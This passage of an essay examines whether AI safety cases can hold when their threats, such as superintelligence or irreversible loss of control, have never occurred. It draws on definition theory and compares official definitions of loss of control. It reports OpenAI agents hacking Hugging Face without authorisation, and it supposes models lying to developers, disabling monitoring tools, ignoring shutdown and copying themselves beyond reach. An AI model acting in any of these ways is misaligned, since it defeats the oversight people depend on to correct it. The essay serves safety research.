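# Whether AI threat concepts must refer to something real for a safety case to hold

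## Safety cases and the objection that their threats do not exist

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators must write one to run a plant, and those responsible for a residential tower in England must write one about fire and structural failure. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some of the dangers in these newer arguments have never occurred, so it is fair to ask what an argument about them could show. For example, nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything, and humanity has not irreversibly lost control of its AI systems.

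### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a plant to have a licence before it can operate. According to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), the standard conditions of that licence include a duty to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Those conditions are still in force. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists one that requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety and another that requires periodic review.

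Other industries usually adopted safety cases only after a disaster. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso accident in Italy followed two years later. From 1984 British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to report on the major accidents possible at their sites and their precautions against them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 men in 1988. The Ministry of Defence made them an essential part of buying equipment in 1996, and AI researchers have taken their definition of a safety case almost word for word from its Defence Standard 00-56.

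*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes a change in regulation that lies behind these episodes. Under the older approach, the regulator lists technical requirements and the operator complies with them. Under the newer one, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that it has met the goal by whatever means suit the system. This flexibility is much of the newer approach's appeal for AI, which has no settled list of technical requirements.

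A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, reported that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. He called the result "paper safety". The Nimrod's safety case failed because its writers did not deal with a danger that physically existed. The worry about AI safety cases is instead that their writers spend their effort on dangers that do not exist.

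The AI literature on safety cases starts with two papers from 2024, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a research programme the same year and described it in *Safety cases at AISI*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of the idea into their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Full safety cases were still an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

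Specialists from the older industries have reservations about how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas a traditional safety case follows a system from initial design to decommissioning. They also note that none of the AI work they cite had been formally peer reviewed.

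### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the writer wants the reader to accept, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own". Evidence is the data or results that bear on the claim, such as the model failing all 50 simulated attacks. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as "the simulated attacks were easier than real ones, and the testers tried hard to make the model succeed, so its failures are informative". People tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues find a claim resting directly on evidence even in a published safety case template about cyberattacks.

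Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible complete case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The claim rests on an inability argument, that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. The writer of the case breaks "capable enough" down into specific red lines and reports tests, expert consultation and the findings of outside attackers to show that the model crosses none of them. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems. But the sketch does show where the burden of proof lies, since the reader is to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

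### Hazards, threat models and capability thresholds

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a hot pipe in a part of an aircraft where fuel can leak. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the leaking fuel catching fire. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Haddon-Cave traced the loss of the Nimrod, an aircraft with such a pipe, to design flaws some 30 years old. Because a hazard need only be a potential source of harm, the pipe was a hazard even on flights when nothing happened.

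AI researchers more often speak of threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could come about, naming the source, the pathway and the damage. For example, a criminal gang uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and locks the staff out of the patient records, and patients die without treatment. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, call a threat model a story of how a risk plays out. They also give a more demanding version from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who asks for an account of how people come to build artificial general intelligence and how it then leads to existential catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues treat "threat model" as the AI field's term for a hazardous event. The match is loose, since an event is only one point in the story, but it shows that engineers had a similar concept long before AI.

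A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. A developer might decide that once a model can find such a flaw in hospital software without human help, only vetted customers may use the model. Thresholds are central to developers' published safety policies, and some model releases have triggered a higher security level. A safety case that reports that a model is below a threshold must also, as Buhl and colleagues point out, justify the threshold by explaining why a model below it is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

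Safety cases depend on threat concepts, which are concepts of dangerous capabilities, dispositions or events, such as "loss of control" or "able to attack a hospital without help". An actual thing or event that falls under a concept is an instance of it, and a concept with no instances is empty.

### The objection

In its simplest form, the objection is that a safety case about superintelligence, or about an AI system that has permanently escaped human control, establishes nothing because neither exists.

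The objection has a reasonable factual premise. AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for "irreversible loss of human control", and said it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It added that nobody could yet write a full safety case for such models, and that anyone who tried would have to assume the results of future experiments.

The phrase "concerns something that does not exist" covers two different situations. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is for the kind of model that developers already have, so testers can examine the model, and only the catastrophe is missing. In AISI's project the model is missing as well, so there is nothing to test. If somebody offered one of AISI's sketches as proof that a system is safe, the objection would be right, because there is no system. AISI offers them for the more modest purpose of working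 out which arguments and experiments a later safety case would need. Anyone raising the objection against a safety case for a real model would need to explain why the absence of a catastrophe undermines the argument, since the safety case is meant to prevent that catastrophe.

### Four questions that the objection runs together

"It does not exist" can be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Is the term meaningful? Could a competent person who knew the facts tell whether something falls under it?
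2. Is the thing possible?
3. Is it likely enough to matter?
4. Is there an instance now?

Settling each of them takes different work. The first requires reading the definition and applying it to cases, and the second requires knowing how the system and its surroundings work. The third requires frequencies where they exist, and otherwise forecasts and expert judgement, which are weaker evidence. The last requires direct observation.

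If an instance of the threat exists now, the threat is possible, and people who can recognise the instance must at least partly understand the term. The absence of an instance shows nothing about meaning or possibility, and it shows little about likelihood unless people have been watching long enough that one would probably have turned up. The objection relies on a "no" to the fourth question, whether an instance exists now, but its conclusion requires a "no" to one of the other three.

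People who distrust AI safety cases may well have one of those other answers in mind. AISI records the view that AI performance could level off before severe risks become possible. Someone who holds that view understands what "loss of control" means but doubts that it can or will happen. AISI replies that nobody knows whether performance will level off, so researchers should prepare for both outcomes. A critic could find that reply weak because it doesn't specify how much preparation is worthwhile, but this is a normal dispute about risk, and pointing out that no superintelligence exists today would not change either side's mind.

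### A tower block that is not on fire

A building can need a fire safety case even if it has never had a fire. In England, a residential building of at least seven storeys or 18 metres needs a safety case report, and the government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, sets out the contents. The person responsible for the building has to describe the possible scenarios, their likelihood and consequences, and the escape routes, fire doors, alarms and emergency plan. They also summarise any past incidents in which fire spread. A new block has no such incidents to summarise, but the rest of the report is still required.

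The four questions can be asked of such a block. "Fire spreads from one flat to the next" is meaningful, and it is possible in any building that contains things that burn. How likely it is depends on the walls, doors and cladding, which is why the guidance covers all three. No such fire is happening now. A leak from a gas main into a kitchen is also a meaningful idea, but it cannot happen in a building with no gas supply, so the writer can rule it out.

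The comparison is limited because other tower blocks have burned, even though this one has not. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 began in one kitchen, spread to the building's outer shell and killed 72 people, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response*. In 2019 researchers drew up a preliminary set of serious scenarios for high-rise buildings for the Joint Regulators' Group, which included the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. They could draw on the literature about past incidents as well as on workshops with people from the sector, according to HSE's *High Rise Residential Buildings*. So the tower block shows that a safety case can hold even if the threat has never occurred in the system under review. Irreversible loss of control has never occurred in any system, and the tower block does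 not show that a safety case can hold under that condition.

The objection does not apply to every AI threat concept, because some of the threats have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* includes the hack among recent incidents caused by misaligned agents, meaning agents that acted against their developers' intentions. The concept "an AI agent attacks an outside organisation without authorisation" therefore refers to a real event, which developers can study when they write a safety case about that threat. OpenAI concluded from the hack that it should not rely solely on sandboxing, which means running a model inside a sealed-off computing environment.

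No irreversible loss of control has occurred. After the hack, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, paused some training and held back a model, none of which it could have done if it had lost control for good. AISI said in 2024 that models lacked the capability for such an event, but the absence of one since then is not enough to show that they still lack it.

The July hack is a borderline case of "loss of control" if the definition leaves out the word "irreversible". The agents did something that their developer had not authorised, and the developer later regained control of them. Further facts about the incident would not settle whether that is enough. It depends on what the writer of the safety case decides the term means, and a stipulative definition could either include or exclude the hack.

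## What a definition commits its author to

A stipulative definition assigns a term a meaning without claiming to match its earlier use. Logicians have rules for stipulation that prevent a writer from establishing that a threat exists merely by defining it, which is a particular worry when the thing defined has never existed. These rules are less strict for a general term such as "superintelligence" than for a name.

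The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of an invented word, "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Anyone who accepts this definition can be certain that raimexes are rational, but learns nothing about whether any exist.

### Two rules for stipulating

Suppose people already have a language, L, in which they state facts and prove things. Adding a defined term gives them a larger language, L+. The standard theory has two requirements:

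- **Conservativeness:** any sentence of L that is provable in L+ was already provable in L.
- **Eliminability:** every sentence of L+ is provably equivalent, in L+, to some sentence of L.

A definition must not imply new facts that can be stated without the new word. For example, defining a word can't make Mercury larger than Venus. People must also always be able to say the same things without using the new word.

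Here is a definition that meets both requirements, if we take the phrases on the right as already understood:

x is a superintelligence =df x is an AI system, and x far outperforms humans at nearly everything.

The sign "=df" means "is by definition". We can eliminate the new word from "no company has built a superintelligence" by writing "no company has built an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything". The definition is also conservative, because we can replace the word with its definition throughout any proof and still have a proof, now in the old language. So anyone who could prove that a superintelligence exists could also prove, without using the word, that such an AI system exists.

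The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a stipulation that fails: "x is G =df x is greater than y and less than 10", where y is unspecified. If y is 3, then 5 is G, and if y is 7, then 5 is not G, so the definition implies a contradiction. An AI threat definition such as "hacks better than humans" can leave the same gap. A model that beats hobbyists but loses to professionals would both meet the definition and fail it until the writer says which humans are meant.

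The theory assumes that the defined term is new to the language, but people have been using "loss of control" for years. Suppose readers already believe that any loss of control would be a catastrophe, and a writer then stipulates that "loss of control" means any action by an AI agent that its developer did not authorise. Readers who keep their old belief can now derive that an agent causes a catastrophe whenever it deletes a file without authorisation. This conclusion does not contain the term "loss of control" and did not follow from their beliefs before, so the definition is not conservative when added to those beliefs. Defining an invented word the same way would have avoided the problem. A writer who keeps the familiar term therefore has to check which existing beliefs about it are still true under the new definition.

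Most definitions of threats are probably what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explications. An explication keeps some central uses of a term and stipulates the rest, and it succeeds if the new meaning serves the purpose for which people wanted the term. In a safety case, a threat term is meant to identify the systems or events that call for safeguards, so a definition of "loss of control" can depart from ordinary usage in borderline cases as long as it still identifies them.

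### "A superintelligence" and "the superintelligence"

Any definition that meets the two requirements is equivalent to one in a standard layout, which logicians call its normal form. The normal forms for a one-place predicate H, which is a general term like "is a superintelligence", and for a name a are:

H(x) =df φ(x)

a = x =df ψ(x)

Here φ(x) and ψ(x) are conditions stated in the old language. In both cases the right-hand side must not contain the defined term or any free variable that is missing from the left-hand side. This is enough for a predicate, but for a name, classical logic also requires a proof that exactly one thing satisfies ψ.

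To see why names need this proof, suppose a writer introduces "the superintelligence", or s for short, as a name for the AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything, without first showing that there is one. Classical logic guarantees that s = s. By the definition, anything identical to s is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything, so s is such a system, and therefore such a system exists. The writer has proved a substantial claim about the world, stated without the new name, from a decision about how to use a word.

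The same definition implies that there is at most one superintelligence. If b and c both meet the condition, then b = s and c = s, so b = c. Without examining any companies, the writer would have ruled out the possibility that two of them might each build one.

A strong version of conservativeness requires a definition to be compatible with every situation that the old language allows. A definition of the predicate "is a superintelligence" meets this requirement, because the predicate is true of nothing in a situation with no superintelligence. But a name has to stand for something in classical logic, so defining one excludes every situation in which there is nothing for it to stand for.

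Function terms have a similar condition. "The worst harm that model x could cause" is legitimate only if every model has exactly one worst harm. If two harms tie for worst for some model, the phrase doesn't pick out a single harm, even though both are real.

Some logics allow names that refer to nothing. In those logics, a writer can define the name "the superintelligence" without proving that a superintelligence exists, though it must still be provable that there is at most one. But a sentence containing the name then no longer implies that the name refers to anything, so the proof above is no longer valid.

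Bertrand Russell instead denied that phrases of the form "the F" are names. On his analysis, "the superintelligence is dangerous" means that there is exactly one superintelligence and it is dangerous. If there is no superintelligence, the sentence is false but still meaningful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* explain, the phrase disappears when the sentence is written out in full, so it doesn't need an object to name.

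The simplest remedy for a safety case is to write "a superintelligence" where it is doubtful that one exists. The writer can still name the model under review, because that model exists and people can point to it.

### How to deny that a threat exists

The sentence "There is no superintelligence" is true, but it is not obvious what it is about. If it is about superintelligence, it seems there must be something for it to be about.

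The German logician Gottlob Frege answered in 1884 that such a sentence is about a concept. His example was that there is no right-angled triangle with three equal straight sides. This sentence assigns the number zero to a concept rather than describing a triangle that doesn't exist. Zero belongs to a concept when nothing falls under it. In Rami's translation (*Notions of Existence in Frege*, 2021), Frege writes that "affirmation of existence is in fact nothing but denial of the number zero".

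Russell treated general terms similarly. In 1918 he analysed "there are unicorns" as "there is an x such that x is a unicorn". Denying it means claiming that no x is a unicorn. Likewise, "there is no superintelligence" means that no x is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything.

The claim "there are no superintelligences" can be true only if the predicate "is a superintelligence" has a meaning. So someone who objects that safety cases are about things that do not exist cannot use this claim as a premise to show that the predicate is meaningless.

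Philosophers disagree about whether this is a full account of existence. Rami argues that even Frege did not think so, and that he used the German for "there is" to talk about concepts but applied "exists" to objects. In his 1973 lecture *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, Kripke holds that "Moses might not have existed" is about Moses himself, not about whether somebody would have done what the Bible reports, since Moses could have lived a quiet life. But this dispute is about sentences that name a particular individual, such as "this model might never have existed". People who deny a threat usually say "there is no F", and on Rami's reading Frege agrees with Russell about those sentences.

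### Defining something into existence

The best-known attempt to prove existence from a definition is the ontological argument for God. Anselm defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be thought. He reasoned that a being that existed only in the mind would be less great than one that also existed in reality, so God must exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Anselm's attempt to prove God's existence from a definition as a breach of the rule for names. In classical logic, the definition of "God" implies that God exists, but it is legitimate only if exactly one being fits the description. Anselm would have had to establish that first, which would have made his argument unnecessary. In a logic that allows names that refer to nothing, the definition may be legitimate, but it does not imply that God exists. Frege objected that existence is a property of concepts, so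 it cannot be one of the features that make up a being's greatness.

A definition in a safety case could inconspicuously assume that a threat is real. Suppose a writer defines "the intelligence explosion" as the coming event in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves beyond human ability, and then discusses when it will happen and how to prepare. "The" commits the writer to there being exactly one such event, and "coming" places it in the future. The writer should instead define "an intelligence explosion" as any event of that kind and then give evidence that one is likely.

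Adding existence to the definition of a predicate doesn't guarantee that anything satisfies it either. If we define a "real superintelligence" as a superintelligence that exists, then every real superintelligence exists, but there could still be none.

Another mistake is to infer that something exists because a phrase for it has a meaning. Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, found this mistake in a paper by C. D. Rollins, who had claimed that an established linguistic practice must include some uses that are free from error. By this reasoning, there must be honest brokers because "honest broker" is an established phrase. Grant called this a "rather perverse form of the ontological argument".

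One objection is that "superintelligence" is meaningless because there are no superintelligences. This assumes that every meaningful general term applies to something. On the same assumption, we could infer that there are honest brokers because the phrase "honest broker" is meaningful. Anyone who thinks we have to investigate whether any brokers are honest should reject both inferences.

### Must a predicate be true of something?

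Some philosophers have defended a version of that premise, the principle of nonvacuous contrast, which requires a genuine predicate to be true of some of the things under discussion and false of others. "Superintelligence" would currently fail because it is true of nothing.

The principle rests on the idea that we use words to tell things apart. If every object were red, we might never have needed the word "red". Norman Malcolm made a closely related claim about pairs of opposites, arguing that if we called all words vague, "vague" would no longer contrast with "clear" and would become useless. Gilbert Ryle argued that a country with no coinage has nothing to counterfeit, and that coins cannot all be counterfeit, because counterfeits must be counterfeits of something.

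Grant replies to Ryle with the example of paintings attributed to Vermeer. Art historians might discover that Vermeer painted none of them. "Genuine Vermeer" would then apply to nothing, yet we would still understand the phrase and would need it to report the discovery. It keeps its meaning because we use "genuine" elsewhere, for example to distinguish real banknotes from forged ones. The definition of superintelligence also consists of words we use elsewhere. A chess program outperforms humans at chess but not at plumbing. We learned what "outperforms" means from cases like these and can apply it to a system that nobody has built.

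Another of Grant's examples is even closer to the case of an absent threat. He imagines a world in which every surface is flat or concave, and allows that its inhabitants might still imagine, define and name convexity. If someone later brought them a convex bowl, they could recognise the shape even though they had never seen it before.

Until the summer of 1945, the term "atomic bomb" applied to nothing. If the principle were right, the term would have been defective while physicists were designing the bomb and acceptable once they had assembled one, although nobody had changed its meaning. Frege's example from mathematics, "right-angled triangle with three equal straight sides", could never become acceptable, yet we prove that there are no such triangles by working out what the phrase implies.

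Grant adds that supposing we are always dreaming could be meaningful even if asserting it were not. This distinction is useful for safety cases, where the reader must often suppose that a model has some ability and then work out what would happen.

The principle is partly right. Grant concedes that "everything is material", in the ordinary sense of "material", is meaningless because the word no longer contrasts with anything. A writer could ruin "loss of control" in a similar way by defining it to cover any program whose behaviour its owner cannot fully predict. Nearly every deployed program would qualify, and the term could no longer pick out the systems that need safeguards. But to avoid this, a writer only has to make clear what would and would not count as a loss of control, whether or not one has ever happened.

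### Kripke's unicorns

Kripke has a stronger argument that the absence of instances can damage a term's meaning. He denies that we can intelligibly say that there are no unicorns but there could have been, although most people would say this.

He starts with the word "tiger", which does not mean "any animal that is yellow with black stripes", because an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but was a reptile inside would not be a tiger. The word refers to a natural kind, a group of things that share an underlying nature. People could refer to tigers long before they knew their biology because tigers existed, and scientists could examine them later.

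Kripke argues that the word "unicorn" is supposed to work in the same way. In the myth, unicorns are a species, but we learn only what they look like, and there are no unicorns to examine. Imagine a possible world with two species that look just like the unicorns of the myth but have very different insides. Nothing determines which of them would be the unicorns, so we cannot say of any possible animal that it would have been a unicorn, only that it would have looked like the unicorns of the myth.

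The obvious reply to Kripke is that we would know a unicorn if we saw one. *Comments on Naming and Necessity* imagines people discovering a species of horse with a pointed horn on an island, and suggests that Kripke would probably share everyone else's intuition that these are unicorns. That may well be right about how people use "unicorn". But if any horned horse would count, then "unicorn" describes an appearance, and Kripke's argument is about words for a hidden nature. The disagreement is then over which sort of word "unicorn" is, and a writer who stipulates a term's meaning can choose which sort it will be.

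Noonan (2021), in *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong*, argues that Kripke's conclusion about unicorns is defensible without his general theory of names, on which a name need not be equivalent to any description. So a writer can't avoid the conclusion just by rejecting the theory. Noonan also separates fictional names such as "Sherlock Holmes", which was a pretence from the start, from names introduced by mistake, such as "Vulcan", which was meant in 1846 to name a planet wrongly believed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury.

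Threat terms are also serious attempts to refer to something, so the mistaken words are the better comparison. Noonan borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. The people of an imaginary country see what looks like a large, black, timid animal in the distance and call it a "bliger". They are actually seeing six animals, with four monkey-like creatures forming the legs, a sloth the trunk and an owl the head. There is no species of bliger, and Noonan holds that no possible situation would count as one with bligers in it.

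Kripke allows an exception for a story that specifies a species precisely, including its internal structure and place on the evolutionary tree. The species' name might then refer to a definite kind even if the author had made it all up. "Unicorn" does not refer to a definite kind because its meaning is supposed to depend on facts about real unicorns, and there are no real unicorns.

### Which threat terms name a hidden nature?

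Kripke's argument does not affect "superintelligence" as defined above, because that definition concerns only what a system can do. If one company built a system with the required abilities out of neural networks and another built one in some unfamiliar way, both would be real superintelligences. The same goes for "able to attack a hospital without help", and for "loss of control" when a writer defines it by what people can no longer do, such as switch the system off.

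"Scheming" is a harder case. People generally use it for an AI system that hides its own aims while pretending to go along with its developers. Suppose a model lies to its developers in a test, and a researcher says that it was only imitating stories about deceptive robots and wasn't really scheming. The researcher is contrasting the lie with real scheming, and should be able to say what real scheming would be, even if no AI system has ever schemed.

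One definition of a schemer is a model that has an aim its developers would reject and conceals that aim because revealing it would make it harder to achieve. This definition covers the model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour, but it specifies those mechanisms by what they do, so any mechanism that plays this role would count. It may be very difficult to find out whether a model has such a mechanism, but the definition does not depend on any model having one.

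The researcher might instead mean by "scheming" whatever mechanism turns out to lie behind certain suspicious behaviour. Written out, this takes two definitions:

m = the mechanism that produces the suspicious behaviour

x is scheming =df x has m

The second line defines a predicate, which has no existence condition of its own. But its definition contains the name m, so the researcher must show that exactly one mechanism produces the behaviour. If some models lie because they are imitating fiction, others because they misunderstood the instructions, and others because training rewarded lying, there is no such mechanism. "Scheming" would then be like "bliger". So a general term can acquire the existence condition for names if its definition contains a name.

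Researchers can have good reasons to want to know the mechanism. A model that lied because it misunderstood its instructions may stop when the instructions are clearer, while a model with a hidden aim may become more careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes nominal definitions, found by studying how a word is used, from real definitions, found by studying the things themselves. A chemist can discover the real definition of gold because there is gold to study. Researchers who want a real definition of scheming need examples of it, and until they have some, they can only stipulate what they are looking for.

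"General intelligence" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, in which case any system that does well enough has it. It can also mean a single underlying capacity that explains why humans do well at so many tasks. In this second sense, the term is more likely than "unicorn" to refer to something real, because there are humans to study, though they might turn out to rely on separate abilities. A machine might also match humans at every task by entirely different means and so lack general intelligence in this sense. It could still find the flaw in the hospital's software and lock the staff out of the patient records, so a safety case about that threat should define its terms by what the machine can do.

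## When a threat concept is coherent enough to use

A definition can obey every rule for stipulation and still be useless in a safety case. For example, "A square circle is a figure that is both square and circular" is conservative and eliminable, and Frege would have accepted "square circle" as a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains that he took a concept to be a function that gives every object one of two values, the True or the False, and that an object falls under the concept if its value is the True. The function for "square circle" is legitimate even though it gives every object the value False.

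But the writer of a safety case wants to find out something about a particular system, and for that a threat concept has to pass three tests:

1. Its conditions do not contradict one another.
2. It keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.
3. Its conditions are definite enough for informed people to judge whether a system or event meets them.

### A threat that nothing could pose

Suppose a company defines a "runaway event" as one in which nobody can stop a model, and which ends when the company's engineers stop it. Perhaps one team wanted the event to be serious, and another wanted an end time for the incident form. No event can meet both conditions, because if the engineers stop the model, then somebody was able to stop it.

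The company can now prove that its model will never cause a runaway event. If the model did cause one, nobody would be able to stop it and the engineers would stop it, which is a contradiction. The proof uses no test results or other facts about the model, so it works equally well for a pocket calculator and for the most dangerous model anyone could build. The company's claim is certainly true, but it gives the reader no reason to think the model is safe.

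Ruling out a gas leak in a tower block with no gas supply is different because that argument depends on a fact about the building that an inspector can check.

### Changing the meaning halfway

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. This can undermine a safety case. Suppose a writer shows that a model could not cause human extinction and concludes that it poses no catastrophic risk. If the top claim is about events with at least 1,000 deaths, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the conclusion does not follow. A reader who checks each sentence separately may miss the mistake, because each sentence may be true even though the inference is invalid.

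Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Toby Ord also include the permanent collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopias. A writer can adopt the narrower meaning, but then needs separate claims about collapse and dystopia.

### Conditions that people can judge

Suppose a safety case claims that a model "will not seriously undermine human oversight", and in 2 of 50 test runs the model turns off one of its four monitoring tools. If nobody defined "seriously" beforehand, the company can decide what it means after seeing the results, and no result would have to count against the claim.

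Frege's standard is too strict here because it requires every object either to fall under a concept or not, and most useful words have borderline cases. "Tall building" is vague, yet a 30-storey tower is clearly tall and a bungalow clearly isn't. A vague threat concept is good enough for a safety case as long as the system under review is not a borderline case, and the writer should give some evidence that it isn't.

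### Incoherent, vague or uninstantiated

Critics who call a threat concept meaningless may mean that it is incoherent, vague, or uninstantiated (empty), and each charge needs different evidence. Showing that a concept is incoherent requires deriving a contradiction from its conditions. Showing that it is vague requires a borderline case that further facts would not settle. Showing that it is uninstantiated requires looking for instances and finding none.

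An incoherent concept never has instances, but a concept can also lack instances while being coherent and precise, as "person over three metres tall" does. Vagueness doesn't prevent a concept from having instances, since many buildings are clearly tall.

### Two official definitions of loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the Code's definition, which covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They also quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a consensus assessment of the evidence on AI risk. That report describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under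 anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

Neither definition contradicts itself, but they disagree about cases:

| Event | EU Code | 2025 Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| A model ignores shutdown commands for an hour, until engineers cut the power | Probably yes | No |
| A thief runs a stolen copy of a model, and it obeys him | Depends on whose ability counts | No |
| Hospital staff stop supervising a system that still obeys commands, and eventually nobody knows how to work without it | No | Probably yes |
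| A model copies itself to thousands of computers, and nobody can find the copies | Yes | Yes |

The hospital case is a "probably yes" in the last column because, as Barrett and colleagues note, the 2025 report counts passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The Code's definition is about an ability that the staff still have, so it leaves out cases like this one, even though it may look like the broader definition.

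Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the same two definitions. They found that the Code does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while the Safety Report's wording suggests that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult.

A safety case that mixes these definitions fails the second test. Suppose a developer finds that its model obeyed the shutdown command in all 500 trials and reports no sign of loss of control. The trials are reasonable evidence about whether people can shut the model down. But a reader with the Safety Report in mind might think the developer's claim also covers slow dependence, which none of the trials examined. Mixing definitions can also cause false alarm. If a model ignores one shutdown command and a newspaper calls this a loss of control, readers may infer that nobody can ever regain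 control of the model. Stix and colleagues worry that such "crying wolf" will make people sceptical about the whole idea of loss of control.

Both definitions are also somewhat vague. "Reliably" could mean 99 times in 100 or 999,999 times in a million. "No clear path" leaves open when the path has to be clear, and to whom. For example, if engineers take three weeks to find a way to remove a model's copies, it is unclear whether there was a loss of control during those weeks.

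The wording seems to have changed since. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, still describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control. ASIS International, a body for security professionals, summarises the same edition as warning that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. On that wording, an event from which people recovered at enormous expense could count, whereas the 2025 definition excludes any event with a clear way back, whatever the expense.

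A definition can also be fairly definite but far too broad. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal that lists several kinds of behaviour under "loss of control", including behaving contrary to instructions. If one item on the list is enough, a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French counts as out of control.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent or limit the bad outcomes. At Level 5 of the institute's scale for such events, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures are ineffective but limited options for containment remain. This description is consistent because people can contain a system without correcting it. For example, a hospital can contain a faulty model by unplugging its network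 cable, but the model remains faulty.

### Replacing a vague term with a sharper one

If a term is vague where it matters, a writer can replace it with a more precise one for a stated purpose, which Carnap called explication. English building safety law does something similar with "tall building" by requiring a safety case report for buildings of at least seven storeys or 18 metres. A fire in a 17-metre block could still kill people, but the law needs a clear threshold for who must write a report, and anyone who can measure a building can apply this one.

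The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its example from mathematics. An ordered pair is two things in a definite order, and mathematicians define it as a set:

⟨x, y⟩ = {{x}, {x, y}}

Mathematicians need ⟨x, y⟩ to equal ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v, and the definition guarantees this. For example, ⟨1, 2⟩ is {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets. The definition also implies that 1 is a member of a member of ⟨1, 2⟩, which is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair. This is harmless because the definition still gives mathematicians everything they want from pairs.

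Stix and colleagues attempt something like this for loss of control. They place 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then name three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
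- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

This should help an official decide what to prepare for first. Stix and colleagues separate a deviation from anything worse by using the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national, although they say none of their boundaries is exact. But both scales measure harm, so they can only grade an event that somebody has already identified as a loss of control. An obedient model that helps a terrorist start a pandemic could score high on both. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. This is a serious omission for a safety case about takeover, because a permanent takeover that people survive is one of the main things "loss of control" usually means.

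Barrett and colleagues use an engineering method in which a controller keeps a system within stated safety constraints, and control is lost when the system operates outside them. This definition is as precise as the constraints. If the constraint is that only a doctor may change a patient's dose, then a single dose change by the hospital's AI system is a loss of control. Using the term this way suits an engineer who wants to find weaknesses while the consequences are still small, though it may sound excessive.

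The writer of a safety case can do the same for a single claim:

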